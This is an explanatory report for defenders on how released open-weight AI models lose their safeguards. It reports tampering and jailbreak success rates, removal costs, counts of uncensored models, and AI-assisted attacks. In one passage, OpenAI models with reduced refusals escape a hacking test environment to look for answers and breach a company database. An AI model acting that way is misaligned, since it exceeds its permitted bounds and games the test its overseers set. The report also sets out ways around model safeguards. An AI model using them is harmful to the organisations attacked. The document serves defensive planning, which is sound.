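# Planning security defences against safeguard-free versions of released AI models

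## What a hosted model's safeguards do and what remains after release

A large language model is a program that produces text and computer code by passing its input through billions of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets in training. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model and change it. Some developers keep the file private and offer a hosted model, which people use through a website or an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. A hosted model runs on computers where the provider can screen, log and refuse requests. Other developers publish the file so that anyone can download it, and their models are called open-weight. Most of the measures that keep AI models from helping criminals are part of the hosted service and do not come with the download.

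Safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and it adjusts the same weights that hold the model's other abilities. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data or tasks. A law firm might use it to adapt a general model to contracts, and someone else might use it to remove the model's refusals. A safeguard-free model is an open-weight model that somebody has altered so that it rarely or never refuses. Sellers and researchers also call these models "uncensored" or "abliterated". Agent software is the program around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps, such as running a command, reading the result and trying again, so a model that could otherwise only describe an attack can attempt one.

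### One request to a hosted model

Suppose a criminal points agent software at a hospital's remote-access server and tells the model to find a flaw and write an exploit, which is working code that uses the flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. If the model is hosted by OpenAI or Anthropic, two American developers, the request meets roughly the following obstacles, some of them at the same time.

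Identity checks determine how much the model may do for the user. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the safeguards for security professionals who verify their identity. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie; organisations also supply a legal name, address and registration number. The highest of the program's three tiers is for teams that test systems such as power grids. It admits at most 25 users per organisation, after a review that includes the US government, and Anthropic still forbids them from carrying out extortion and denial-of-service attacks. The criminal has no such approval, so the stricter default settings apply.

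The provider then screens the request with classifiers, smaller AI systems that sort text by type. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that decides whether a message concerns cybersecurity or biology, and a slower model that examines flagged messages and blocks high-risk answers. On a deliberately difficult test set, the combined system caught 80.6% of the high-risk cyber cases and 94.8% of the biological ones. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it instead had a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer flagged requests. Vetted defenders received the same underlying model under the name Mythos 5, which differed from the public product only in having the cyber classifiers lifted.

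If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it. A model's refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that it refuses. OpenAI measures this rate using jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, the new Astra model refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused only 59%.

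Screening continues while the model is answering. For the two larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI runs classifiers on the model's internal activations, the intermediate values it computes to produce each word. When these suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text being sent to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. The answer then either resumes or stops.

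The developer of a hosted model can also keep a record of each exchange. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, partly to find attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a technique that summarises individual interactions and then searches the summaries for account-level problems. Such records support investigations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in some cases sharing what it learned with the authorities.

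Rate limits and prices also hinder attacks, although their main purpose is commercial. On two of Anthropic's subscription plans, customers can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable and Mythos models, after which they pay by use or switch models. At launch, the price was $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $50 per million output tokens. An attack that needs thousands of attempts therefore costs the attacker money, and the provider can see and limit how fast those attempts are made.

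Accounts that keep triggering the monitors can be banned. OpenAI passes them to automated and sometimes manual review, and may restrict, suspend or close them. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. Those totals cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions, so they are a poor measure of how many hackers Anthropic caught.

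None of these layers is fully secure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. A criminal would lack AISI's privileged access to the safeguards, but AISI expected further testing to find more such jailbreaks. The provider can fix weaknesses after they are found. OpenAI reproduced and countered the jailbreaks that AISI reported, and a fix on the provider's servers reaches every user at once. Anthropic likewise kept revising Fable 5's biology safeguards after launch, and by August 2026 flagged requests went to a newer substitute model, Opus 5.

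As a last resort, a developer can withdraw a hosted model. At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed the grounds, which it understood to be a narrow jailbreak that had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It still complied, and because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, it disabled both models for everyone, as Fortune (2026) reported. The order took effect within hours, and Anthropic later restored access.

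### The same request to a downloaded copy

When a criminal downloads an open-weight model and runs it on private or rented hardware, nobody asks for identification, and the provider keeps no log and has no account to ban. No classifier screens the requests unless the criminal installs one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can ship filters with the weights but that users can trivially disable them.

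OpenAI's testing of GPT-5.6 Sol gives an idea of how much protection the outer layers add. With OpenAI's best universal jailbreak and the blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark built on known software vulnerabilities, almost the same share as without the jailbreak. With the blocking on, the same jailbreak succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened its defences. GPT-5.6 Sol is not available for download, but anyone running their own copy of an open-weight model can do so without this blocking.

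Only the refusals remain after release, because they are part of the weights. They may not stop the hospital attack even in an unaltered copy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop exploits step by step. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused but complied when asked again a few times. A criminal who wants a more dependable way around refusals can alter the weights.

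In the table below, "gone" means the control no longer applies once someone downloads the model, "removable" means it stays in the weights until someone removes it, and "unaffected" means it never depended on the provider. The middle columns show arrangements between a hosted model and a private copy.

| Control | Hosted model, own account | Hosted model, stolen credentials | Open-weight model on a third party's servers | Paid service selling unrestricted access | Downloaded copy |
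|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Yes, stricter for advanced cyber work | Thief passes as the victim | Up to the host | Up to the seller | Gone |
| Screening of requests and answers | Yes | Yes, at the victim's level of access | Up to the host | Only if a hosted model sits behind the service | Gone |
| Refusals from safety training | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the host runs an altered model | Seller claims to have removed or bypassed them | Removable |
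| Logging | By the provider | By the provider, under the victim's name | Up to the host | Up to the seller | Gone |
| Limits on volume and spending | Provider's limits, user's bill | Victim's limits, victim's bill | Host's limits and prices | Seller's plan | Gone |
| Account bans | Yes | Yes, once somebody notices | Yes, but the user can change hosts | Up to the seller | Gone |
| Later fixes and withdrawal | Yes | Yes | Host can drop the model; other copies remain | Only if a hosted model sits behind the service | Gone |
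| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | Holds | Holds | Holds until somebody trains it in | Depends on the model | Removable, with more effort |
| The target's own patches, access controls and monitoring | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The row on missing knowledge describes a newer safeguard, in which a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data so that the model has less to reveal once its refusals are removed. Casper and colleagues report that this has worked for some biological topics and failed in at least one attempt. They treat whether it can work for hacking knowledge as an open question, because knowledge that helps attackers also helps defenders.

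Safeguards on third-party hosts are the hardest to describe because they vary from one company to the next. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, and cautioned that tests through commercial hosts might give different results, especially on safeguards. A planner who reads that a model refuses some request should check who hosted the copy the testers used.

When someone uses a hosted model through stolen credentials, the provider's classifiers still read everything the thief sends, but the account no longer identifies the person using it, and the spending limit fails because somebody else pays. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes criminals who break into companies' accounts with AI providers and use or resell the access. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reported fraudulent charges of more than $100,000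 in a single day. David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, reports from the same Google research that charges to some victims reached $1 million before the access ended. One reseller, which Google believes runs on stolen keys, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use. The worst case is a victim with verified access, because the thief would inherit the relaxed safeguards too. Anthropic seems to have this in mind, since its verification program requires members to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 even the lowest tier may no longer use long-lived keys.

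### Why release cannot be undone

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models, one hosted and one with published weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same for users of gpt-oss-120b once it had published the weights, and people were downloading that model more than three million times a month. A developer can stop distributing a file, which makes it harder to find, but has no reliable way to recall the copies that others already hold. It can also publish a safer version, but attackers can keep using the old one.

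Control over an open-weight model therefore has to come before publication, and that period can be short. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 Z.ai was limiting GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in controlled environments. The model had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol, though it trailed Sol on a test of exploit development. noze's *GLM-5.3* records that Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline. After that date, an order like the one Anthropic received in June could still have closed Z.ai's website, but it could not have recalled the model.

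AISI points out that an organisation can run an open-weight model privately, without sending data to the developer, and rely on a version that no supplier can change or retire. A hospital's defenders get these benefits as well as its attackers, and can test their systems against the same model file that an attacker might use.

### The planning assumption

A threat model is a written account of who might attack, with what means, by what route and to what effect. In its threat model for GPT-5.6, OpenAI judged that attacks on well-defended targets still demand skills, money and equipment that many groups lack, so it aimed its safeguards at moderately skilled people with few resources who attack poorly defended systems in bulk. A threat model for an open-weight model of similar ability has to include the same people, but it can't assume, as one for a hosted model can, that the provider will block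 some of them.

Defenders can rarely find out which version of a model an attacker has, because a privately run copy sends no usage data to anyone else. If they wrongly plan for the guarded version, their defences will rely on refusals that don't happen, while the opposite mistake only leads to some unnecessary work. It is therefore prudent to assume that the attacker has a safeguard-free model.

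1. **The attacker has removed the refusals.** Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so that resistance to tampering can at best make the job onerous. The defender gives no credit for a high refusal rate in the developer's published tests.

2. **The attacker may have trained the model further.** Removing refusals exposes abilities that a model already has, whereas further training can add new ones, and researchers have already found open-weight models that somebody had fine-tuned for malicious tasks. Published test results usually stop short of this. CAISI tested no model with its refusals removed, and AISI made no special effort at elicitation, the work of getting the most capability out of a model by training, tools or repeated attempts. AISI expects that its figures slightly understate what open-weight models can do.

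3. **No provider limits the attacker's volume or spending.** A failed attempt costs only computing time, and the attacker can repeat it, or run many copies at once, without tripping a rate limit or drawing a reviewer's attention. Hardware, electricity and money still set a ceiling, which a defender has to estimate from the attacker's likely budget because no provider's price list or usage cap will supply it.

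## How reliably safety training is removed and what the model loses

To test whether attackers are likely to remove a model's refusals, researchers alter a copy of the model, send both versions the same harmful requests and count the refusals. They then give both versions the same ability tests to check for damage. Comparisons from 2026 cover models ranging from very small ones to GLM-5.3, which CAISI rated in September as the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks. These comparisons leave little doubt that refusals can be removed. The evidence that altered models keep their abilities is good but weaker, because most of it comes from tests much shorter than a real attack.

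### How few refusals remain

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells hosted models that compete with GLM-5.3. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the rate for each technique. Testers succeeded 64% of the time by misleading an unaltered copy about the purpose of the work, 92% with a technique open only to someone who controls how the model runs, and 100% with a copy whose refusals Anthropic had removed. Anthropic ran each variant 50 times, so the 64% could be out by ten points or more in either direction.

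Fasano and colleagues add that these attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Vonk says, however, that Anthropic could try only the misleading explanation on Claude, because the other two techniques need access that its API doesn't provide. The comparison shows the benefit of keeping the weights private, but it isn't evidence that Claude's refusals would survive if somebody had the weights.

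Anthropic also counted refusals directly, and Vonk reports that the rate fell from over 90% of clearly harmful requests to between 2% and 12%. The higher figure overstates the original protection, because refusing blunt requests mainly stops people who say what they are doing. When testers gave the same unaltered model a false reason for an attack, it went along in about two out of three runs.

With some models, an attacker may not need to remove the safety training. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, tested DeepSeek V4-Pro for its *Security Stress Test* (2026). Low-skill attackers got past the built-in safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested, including cyberattacks. A public jailbreak written for the previous model also worked without changes.

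Z.ai had tried to make GLM-5.3 safer. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), the company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It also held the weights back after the launch on 14 August to finish its safety work. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay. Vonk notes that Anthropic's report leaves out the delay when it describes the model as released without meaningful safeguards. But the screening and monitoring stayed on Z.ai's servers when the weights were released, and the trained refusals were then removed from the model.

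The cleanest comparison comes from a break-in at Prime Intellect, a company that runs open-weight models on its own servers and sells access to them. *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (Prime Intellect, 2026) describes how an intruder replaced a copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with a safeguard-free version, which answered customers' requests for 53 hours. The intruder left the surrounding software and settings alone, so any change in behaviour had to come from the weights. The company tested both versions on three sets of harmful prompts. The original refused 600 of 653 prompts and the substitute refused 3. The original refused 98 of 100 prompts on JailbreakBench, 304 of 313 on StrongREJECT and 198 of 240 on HarmBench, while the substitute refused 1, 2 and 0 respectively.

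Those results concern two models, and others might resist tampering better. OpenAI reduced refusals to near zero when it altered its own gpt-oss. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 trial settings for each kind. It scored the results with StrongREJECT, which can also grade answers from 0 to 1 by whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. From each set of 40 trials, it kept the most harmful version that had lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

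All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74 after the attacks. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no special protection reached 0.86 to 0.90. One of these, Mistral-7B-Instruct, had already scored 0.64 before the attacks, so it had less safety training to remove. Training methods designed to make refusals harder to remove have so far mostly failed against attackers who adapt to them.

The University of Waterloo's announcement of the study, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, describes the 21 models as leading, but none has more than 8 billion weights, so they may not represent models that need a data centre. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran a smaller set of trials on two larger models. Qwen3-32B reached 0.88, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama under the same kind of attack. Larger size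 gave no protection in these trials, and the GLM-5.3 result shows the same pattern in a model near the top of the open-weight field.

Two of the nine kinds of tampering used only harmless training data, such as a company might use to adapt a model to its work. Both still made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, though less so than deliberate tampering did. A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model for its staff should not expect the copy to refuse harmful requests as often as the original.

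### What removal costs

Anthropic's attempt to remove GLM-5.3's refusals took about 2,200 hours on GPUs, the processors that run AI models, and cost roughly $4,400, according to Vonk's account of the report. The reported price of $1,200 is Anthropic's estimate, from a footnote, for a team with previous experience, which would need closer to 600 hours. Both figures work out at $2 per GPU hour, so neither includes wages. A first-time attacker without the right skills would presumably need more time, and perhaps more money.

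Most attackers can avoid even that expense, because only one person has to remove the safety training and publish the result. Altered versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. The Prime Intellect intruder used an altered copy that was already public, and so paid nothing for the removal. A careful group might still prefer to do its own removal. Casper and colleagues warn that when a model passes between many parties, any of them can introduce harmful behaviour, including hidden backdoors. A criminal who downloads a stranger's altered model takes that risk too.

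A model the size of GLM-5.3 is harder to run than to obtain. It does not fit on a laptop and needs data-centre hardware, which an attacker has to rent, buy or steal. That expense is the same whether or not the model's refusals have been removed, so it belongs in an estimate of the attacker's budget but is no reason to rely on the refusals.

The first two rows of the table give refusal rates, and the TamperBench rows give harmfulness scores, where higher means more harmful.

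| Source | Model | Before removal | After removal | Cost or effort | Capability before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests, as reported by Vonk | GLM-5.3 | Refused over 90% | Refused 2% to 12% | About $4,400; estimated $1,200 for an experienced team | No drop on science questions |
| Prime Intellect | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Refused 98%, 97% and 83% on three tests | Refused 1%, 0.6% and 0% | None for the intruder, who used a public copy | "Unaffected" on GPQA Diamond and τ-bench; notice gives no scores |
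| Hossain and colleagues | All 21 models | Varied by model | Worst case above 0.74 for every model | 40 trials per kind of tampering | Loss of at most 10% of the original MMLU-Pro score |
| Hossain and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.64 | 0.90 | 40 trials per kind of tampering | Loss of at most 10% of the original MMLU-Pro score |
| Hossain and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, with no limit on damage | – | Highest score found, whatever the damage | 40 trials per kind of tampering | MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18% |

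### Whether removal damages the model

A model's refusals depend on the same weights as its abilities, so it is reasonable to expect that removing the refusals will harm those abilities. If the harm were large, defenders could plan for a weaker attacker than they would expect from the model's published scores.

The last row of the table is the best evidence for this view. When the search selected only for the highest harmfulness score, regardless of what else the model lost, Qwen3-8B lost more than two thirds of its MMLU-Pro score and ended little above guessing on a test with up to ten options per question. The damaged version would agree to help with an attack and then give poor help. Hossain and colleagues draw the same conclusion, so they count a model as successfully tampered with only if it keeps most of its general ability.

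Even with that limit, they found a highly effective attack on every model. The 10% in the table is the maximum loss they allowed, so the versions they kept may have lost less. A model that starts at 59%, for example, had to score at least 53%. Raising the limit to 20% produced more harmful versions, most clearly in two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. So there is a trade-off between harmfulness and capability, at least in some small models, but an attacker can get most of what they want while giving up little capability.

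Serious damage is also easy to spot. In the TamperBench trials, when a model lost 10% or more on MMLU-Pro, it lost at least as much on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding in 79% to 89% of cases, depending on the test. An attacker who tries a few ordinary tasks will notice a badly damaged copy and can look for a better one. Defenders should therefore plan around the good copies, even if many in circulation are poor.

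In the two cases from outside TamperBench, testers reported no loss. Anthropic saw no drop on science questions after altering GLM-5.3. Prime Intellect reports that the intruder's model was unaffected on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, and τ-bench, which tests whether a model can use tools and follow rules during a task. Those were the only two capability tests, although *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the swap as invisible to every capability test. Without the scores, outsiders can't tell whether "unaffected" means identical or a point or two lower.

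The incident still shows that a model's refusals can change with little effect on ordinary work. A customer who ran either capability test during those 53 hours would have had no reason to suspect a swap. The swap became public after OpenRouter, which had been sending customers' requests to Prime Intellect, emailed those affected and one of them posted the message. Prime Intellect does not log requests, so it could only advise customers who depended on the model's refusals to review their own records.

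A refusal test would have quickly exposed the substitute. Even on HarmBench, where the original model refused least often, it had only about a one in 6,000 chance of answering five randomly chosen prompts in a row. The substitute answered all 240 prompts. An organisation that relies on somebody else's copy of an open-weight model can add a few such prompts to its routine checks.

None of these comparisons ran the same long attacks with a model before and after removal, so they don't directly show how removal affects a long attack. Suppose an intrusion takes 50 steps, and removal lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 98%. That change would barely show on a science test, but if a single mistake ended the attack, the chance of finishing would fall from about 61% to 36%. Real agent software can notice an error and try again, which makes the effect smaller, and the τ-bench result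 is evidence against a large loss of this kind.

Removing safety training can also raise a model's score. A model that refuses a hacking task fails it even if it could have done it, so a test of the guarded version may understate what the weights can do. That gain could easily outweigh a loss of one or two points elsewhere. Researchers have mostly failed to find a loss of ability in well-made altered copies, so defenders have little basis for assuming that a model is less capable because someone has altered it.

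### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

The strongest argument against treating every released model as fully dangerous is that the developer may have filtered dangerous material out of the training data. An attacker who removes such a model's refusals will get little useful help on the filtered subject. To restore the ability, the attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it, and people who need a model's help with a subject are often badly placed to do that. The TamperBench results don't contradict this argument, because Hossain and colleagues tested only protections that work through refusal.

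The main experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological risks out of the training data. In their review, Casper and colleagues cite it among the studies that greatly reduced what models know about such topics. They also conclude from recent research that filtered models resist attempts to teach them harmful behaviour from a small number of examples. Trained refusals lack this resistance. Kyle O'Brien is an author of both papers, so the review is not an independent check on the experiment, although it reports failures as well as successes.

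The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. It also discarded many harmless documents, which a developer who wants a model to be good at biology may not accept. A mistake in the filter is a bigger problem, because a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that it didn't work, and might then have to start again.

Filtering training data seems to help most when it covers a whole field of science or engineering. Casper and colleagues report that it does not create durable safeguards against simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or willingness to answer harmful requests, or against knowledge of some narrower scientific topics. It also failed in a test on gpt-oss. They suspect that the details of the filtering matter, but developers often don't publish how much data they removed, so outsiders struggle to work out why some attempts succeed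 and others fail. It is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering, or whether a model can piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless sources.

Filtering training data looks less promising for hacking than for biology, although Casper and colleagues leave the question open. A developer can remove much of what has been written about dangerous viruses and still sell a good programming assistant. But writing an exploit involves reading unfamiliar code, finding mistakes in it and testing guesses, which are the abilities programmers pay for. A filter might remove published exploits and hacking tutorials, but a model that is good enough at programming could probably work out much of what they contain.

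Agent software further weakens the protection from filtering training data. Filtering limits what is in the model's weights, but a model that can search the web or read a folder of documents doesn't have to rely on them alone. An attacker can also include a description of a known flaw in the request. Supplying knowledge this way is much easier in computer security, where defenders publish the details of flaws so that others can fix them, than in fields where the important knowledge is scarce or takes practice to apply.

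Filtering training data also can't help with models that are already public. Developers find it hard to remove knowledge a model has already learned, and training a future version of GLM on filtered data would not make GLM-5.3 any less capable.

### What to assume about a released model

A defender can reasonably start by assuming that any open-weight model will refuse nothing and keep the abilities measured in the unaltered version, and that removing its safeguards will cost nothing. Measured refusal rates after removal are slightly above zero, but an attacker can rephrase the few requests that fail, and Anthropic's altered copy of GLM-5.3 complied with every simulated attack. If a planner wants to allow for removal damaging the model's abilities, a second estimate with capability reduced by 10% is enough to show whether this would change any decision. For most defences it won't. For example,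 a hospital with an unpatched remote-access server is not much safer if the model attacking it succeeds 45% of the time instead of 50%.

These settings apply from the day the weights are published. Somebody may take a few days to produce a good safeguard-free copy, but the defender can't count on that time to prepare, because the unaltered GLM-5.3 could be misled from the start.

Until a model's weights are published, a planner can treat it as a hosted model, provided the plan also gives the publication date. GLM-5.3's weights were released no more than two weeks after its launch, which is less time than many organisations take to install an urgent patch.

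Filtering training data can justify a lower estimate of what a model can do in a particular field, but the evidence has to be specific. The developer should have said what it removed, and outside testers should have tried to restore the knowledge through further training and to supply it through documents and search. A developer's statement that it filtered data for safety isn't enough, given the failed attempt with gpt-oss. Biosecurity planners may encounter a model that passes such tests, but there is not yet a good reason to lower estimates of what models can do in cyberattacks.

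An attacker's resources can also justify a different estimate. Someone with only a laptop cannot run GLM-5.3 and must use a smaller model or pay for access to larger machines. If the attacker uses a smaller model, the planner should look up what that model can do and still assume it will refuse nothing, because most of the models in TamperBench were about that size and tampering overcame the safeguards in every one.

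Investigators sometimes recover the model an attacker used and can measure its refusals and abilities directly. They may find that it was a badly damaged copy, which helps explain the incident, but the next attacker can download a better one.

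## Who has safeguard-free models and what attackers are seen to use

Anyone can get a safeguard-free model, and thousands are available. Researchers can count the models on public sites and their downloads, but it is much harder to find out who uses them in attacks, because most public reports of AI-assisted attacks either concern hosted models or don't identify the model.

### How many safeguard-free models there are

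The largest count comes from Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. They studied Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing open-weight models, which held more than 700,000 language models by June 2024. Testing every model would have taken too long, so they relied on publishers' descriptions, which often name the older model and the data that a new model came from. A model built from one that refuses nothing will probably refuse nothing either. The researchers mapped these relationships among 17,104 models, marked 1,218 they already knew to be uncensored, and trained a program to infer the status of the others. It identified 11,598 uncensored models. They tested 84 of these at random and all were uncensored, so the program was probably wrong about fewer than 4% of them.

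Lin and colleagues counted any model without proper safeguards, so the 11,598 include both models that somebody has altered and models that never had safety training. One that never had it is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary starting point for building other models, with more than 19 million downloads.

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched the same site for words that publishers use to advertise missing safeguards, and found 8,608 repositories, most of which hold a single model. The total probably includes some models that nobody altered to remove refusals, because "roleplay" was one of the search terms, and it omits altered models whose publishers didn't advertise the change. Sokhansanj also gave unsafe requests to 20 of the altered models. They complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models, and some of the smaller ones complied as often as models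 several times their size. More than half of the models in the survey came in a format designed for ordinary home computers.

*The guardrails problem just played out on both sides*, by the security company ThreatDown, gives a newer and narrower count. ThreatDown counted only models whose publishers had labelled them with terms such as "uncensored". It found more than 6,000, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. Publishers added 75 such models in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026, the busiest month. ThreatDown's total is lower than the two earlier ones because its definition is stricter, so the difference doesn't mean that the supply has shrunk. The three counts overlap, so they can't be added together.

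Hugging Face's rules forbid some of this material, but Lin and colleagues found that the company acted only after a user complained. A third of the uncensored models in the study had also spread to five other hosting platforms.

### Buying access to an altered model

An attacker who can't afford the data-centre hardware that GLM-5.3 needs can now pay someone else to run it. SC Media, summarising a TechCrunch report, describes a company that runs altered versions of GLM-5.3 and other open-weight models and sells access through a web browser or an API. Its co-founder says the aim is to let defenders reproduce what attackers do, and some security firms find the service useful for that. The company offers a filter that customers can set up themselves, but it has not yet introduced robust identity checks.

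The service lets people with little money or technical skill use GLM-5.3, but it is less private than a downloaded copy because the company could record their requests or answer a police inquiry. A well-funded group with something to hide would still have good reason to run its own copy.

Smaller services built on uncensored models already existed. Lin and colleagues found 52 among the 188 AI web applications they examined. They also found 32 listings about such models on three underground forums, where experienced members showed newcomers how to build cheap substitutes for the chatbots that criminals sell to each other. The listings were mostly about erotic role-play, malicious code and help with hacking.

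### Why downloads do not count attackers

The 22 million downloads in ThreatDown's count could have come from far fewer people. Sokhansanj explains that Hugging Face counts downloads of a repository and doesn't publish how many separate users made them. Someone who loads the same model onto a new rented computer every morning adds about 30 downloads a month. But the figures also miss some use, because Hugging Face hides the counts for some repositories, people share copies elsewhere, and one downloaded file can serve thousands of customers of a paid service.

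Most people who download these models are probably not criminals. Lin and colleagues found 229 open-source applications built on uncensored models. Most of these applications are for unrestricted chat, and some are for erotic stories and role-play.

Security staff also have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. In 2026, an intruder reached Hugging Face's production database, and the company gave the attack logs to a commercial AI model. The model refused to analyse them because it couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own servers. According to ThreatDown, the intruder was a group of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had reduced their refusals for a test of hacking ability, and they had escaped the test environment to look for the answers.

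Download figures are therefore good evidence that attackers can easily get a safeguard-free model, but they can't show how many have done so, since a criminal group needs only one copy.

### What attackers have been seen to use

Attackers began to rely on agent software during 2026. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers used AI in the last three months of 2025 to speed up reconnaissance, deception and malware writing. In March, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) described early experiments with AI agents but no large-scale use. By late November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had abused one agent program to speed up reconnaissance, password attacks and break-ins through web applications.

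ARTEX is agent software that a Chinese developer published in July 2026 for testing network security. The operator supplies a target and a goal, then one AI agent plans the next step and others carry it out. IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026), which draws on research by the security company Wiz, reports that investigators found signs of ARTEX in attacks on South Korean banks in late September and on Japanese companies in October. The developer stopped publishing the code on 8 October, by which time other people had made more than 12,000 copies.

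Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese government, used ARTEX AI agents against ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that the group had been breaking into government, defence, finance and energy organisations since September. Most of its attempts failed, but it gained privileged access within three hours in several cases. Le Fil IA's *Octobre noir* (2026), an automated French news summary, reports more than 2,250 targeted organisations and about 2,900 login attempts a minute. It also mentions four operators that the security company CrowdStrike had caught running campaigns with AI agents. One of these campaigns affected at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina.

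None of these accounts names the model the attackers used. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the operator connects one through an API. myITforum's *ARTEX Explained* lists Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and GLM among the models it can use. A private copy of an open-weight model can answer the same kind of API request as a commercial service, so finding ARTEX on a network does not show which of the two the attacker used.

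When investigators do name a model, it is usually a hosted one. seldon.report's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) summarises an espionage campaign against 30 targets in which Chinese state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for 80% to 90% of the work. Google caught attackers posing as security experts to get a model's help finding flaws in routers. VPNCentral's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage* reports that a group Microsoft calls Coral Sleet jailbroke a model to make it write malicious code.

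Other attackers hide their identity by using somebody else's account or a large number of fake ones. Besides the trade in stolen credentials, Google has described, in a report that traeai reposted, services that sign up for accounts automatically and pass customers' requests through them. Customers get anonymous access to the best models and avoid the usage limits, sometimes by exploiting the provider's free trials.

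The best evidence of attackers using an open-weight model comes from Deepwatch, a security company. It describes a campaign against government systems, supply chains and financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. The attackers used DeepSeek V4-Pro for reasoning and Claude Code to carry out the commands. DeepSeek V4-Pro can be downloaded or used as a hosted service, and Deepwatch's summary does not make clear which the attackers did. The summary also does not show that they altered the model. They may not have needed to, given how easily FAR.AI's testers got past its safeguards.

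Two other accounts do not identify the model the attackers used. Ankura relays a report by the security company Sysdig on JadePuffer, which appears to be the first ransomware operation that an AI agent ran from start to finish. HSToday's *Adversaries weaponize and target AI at scale according to threat hunting report* describes a North Korean group that used AI to write false CVs, appear in job interviews under fake identities and then do the jobs.

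| Case | Route to the model | Evidence about the model | Evidence about the people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage against 30 targets | Hosted | Names Claude Code | Blames Chinese state-sponsored attackers, without giving grounds | seldon.report |
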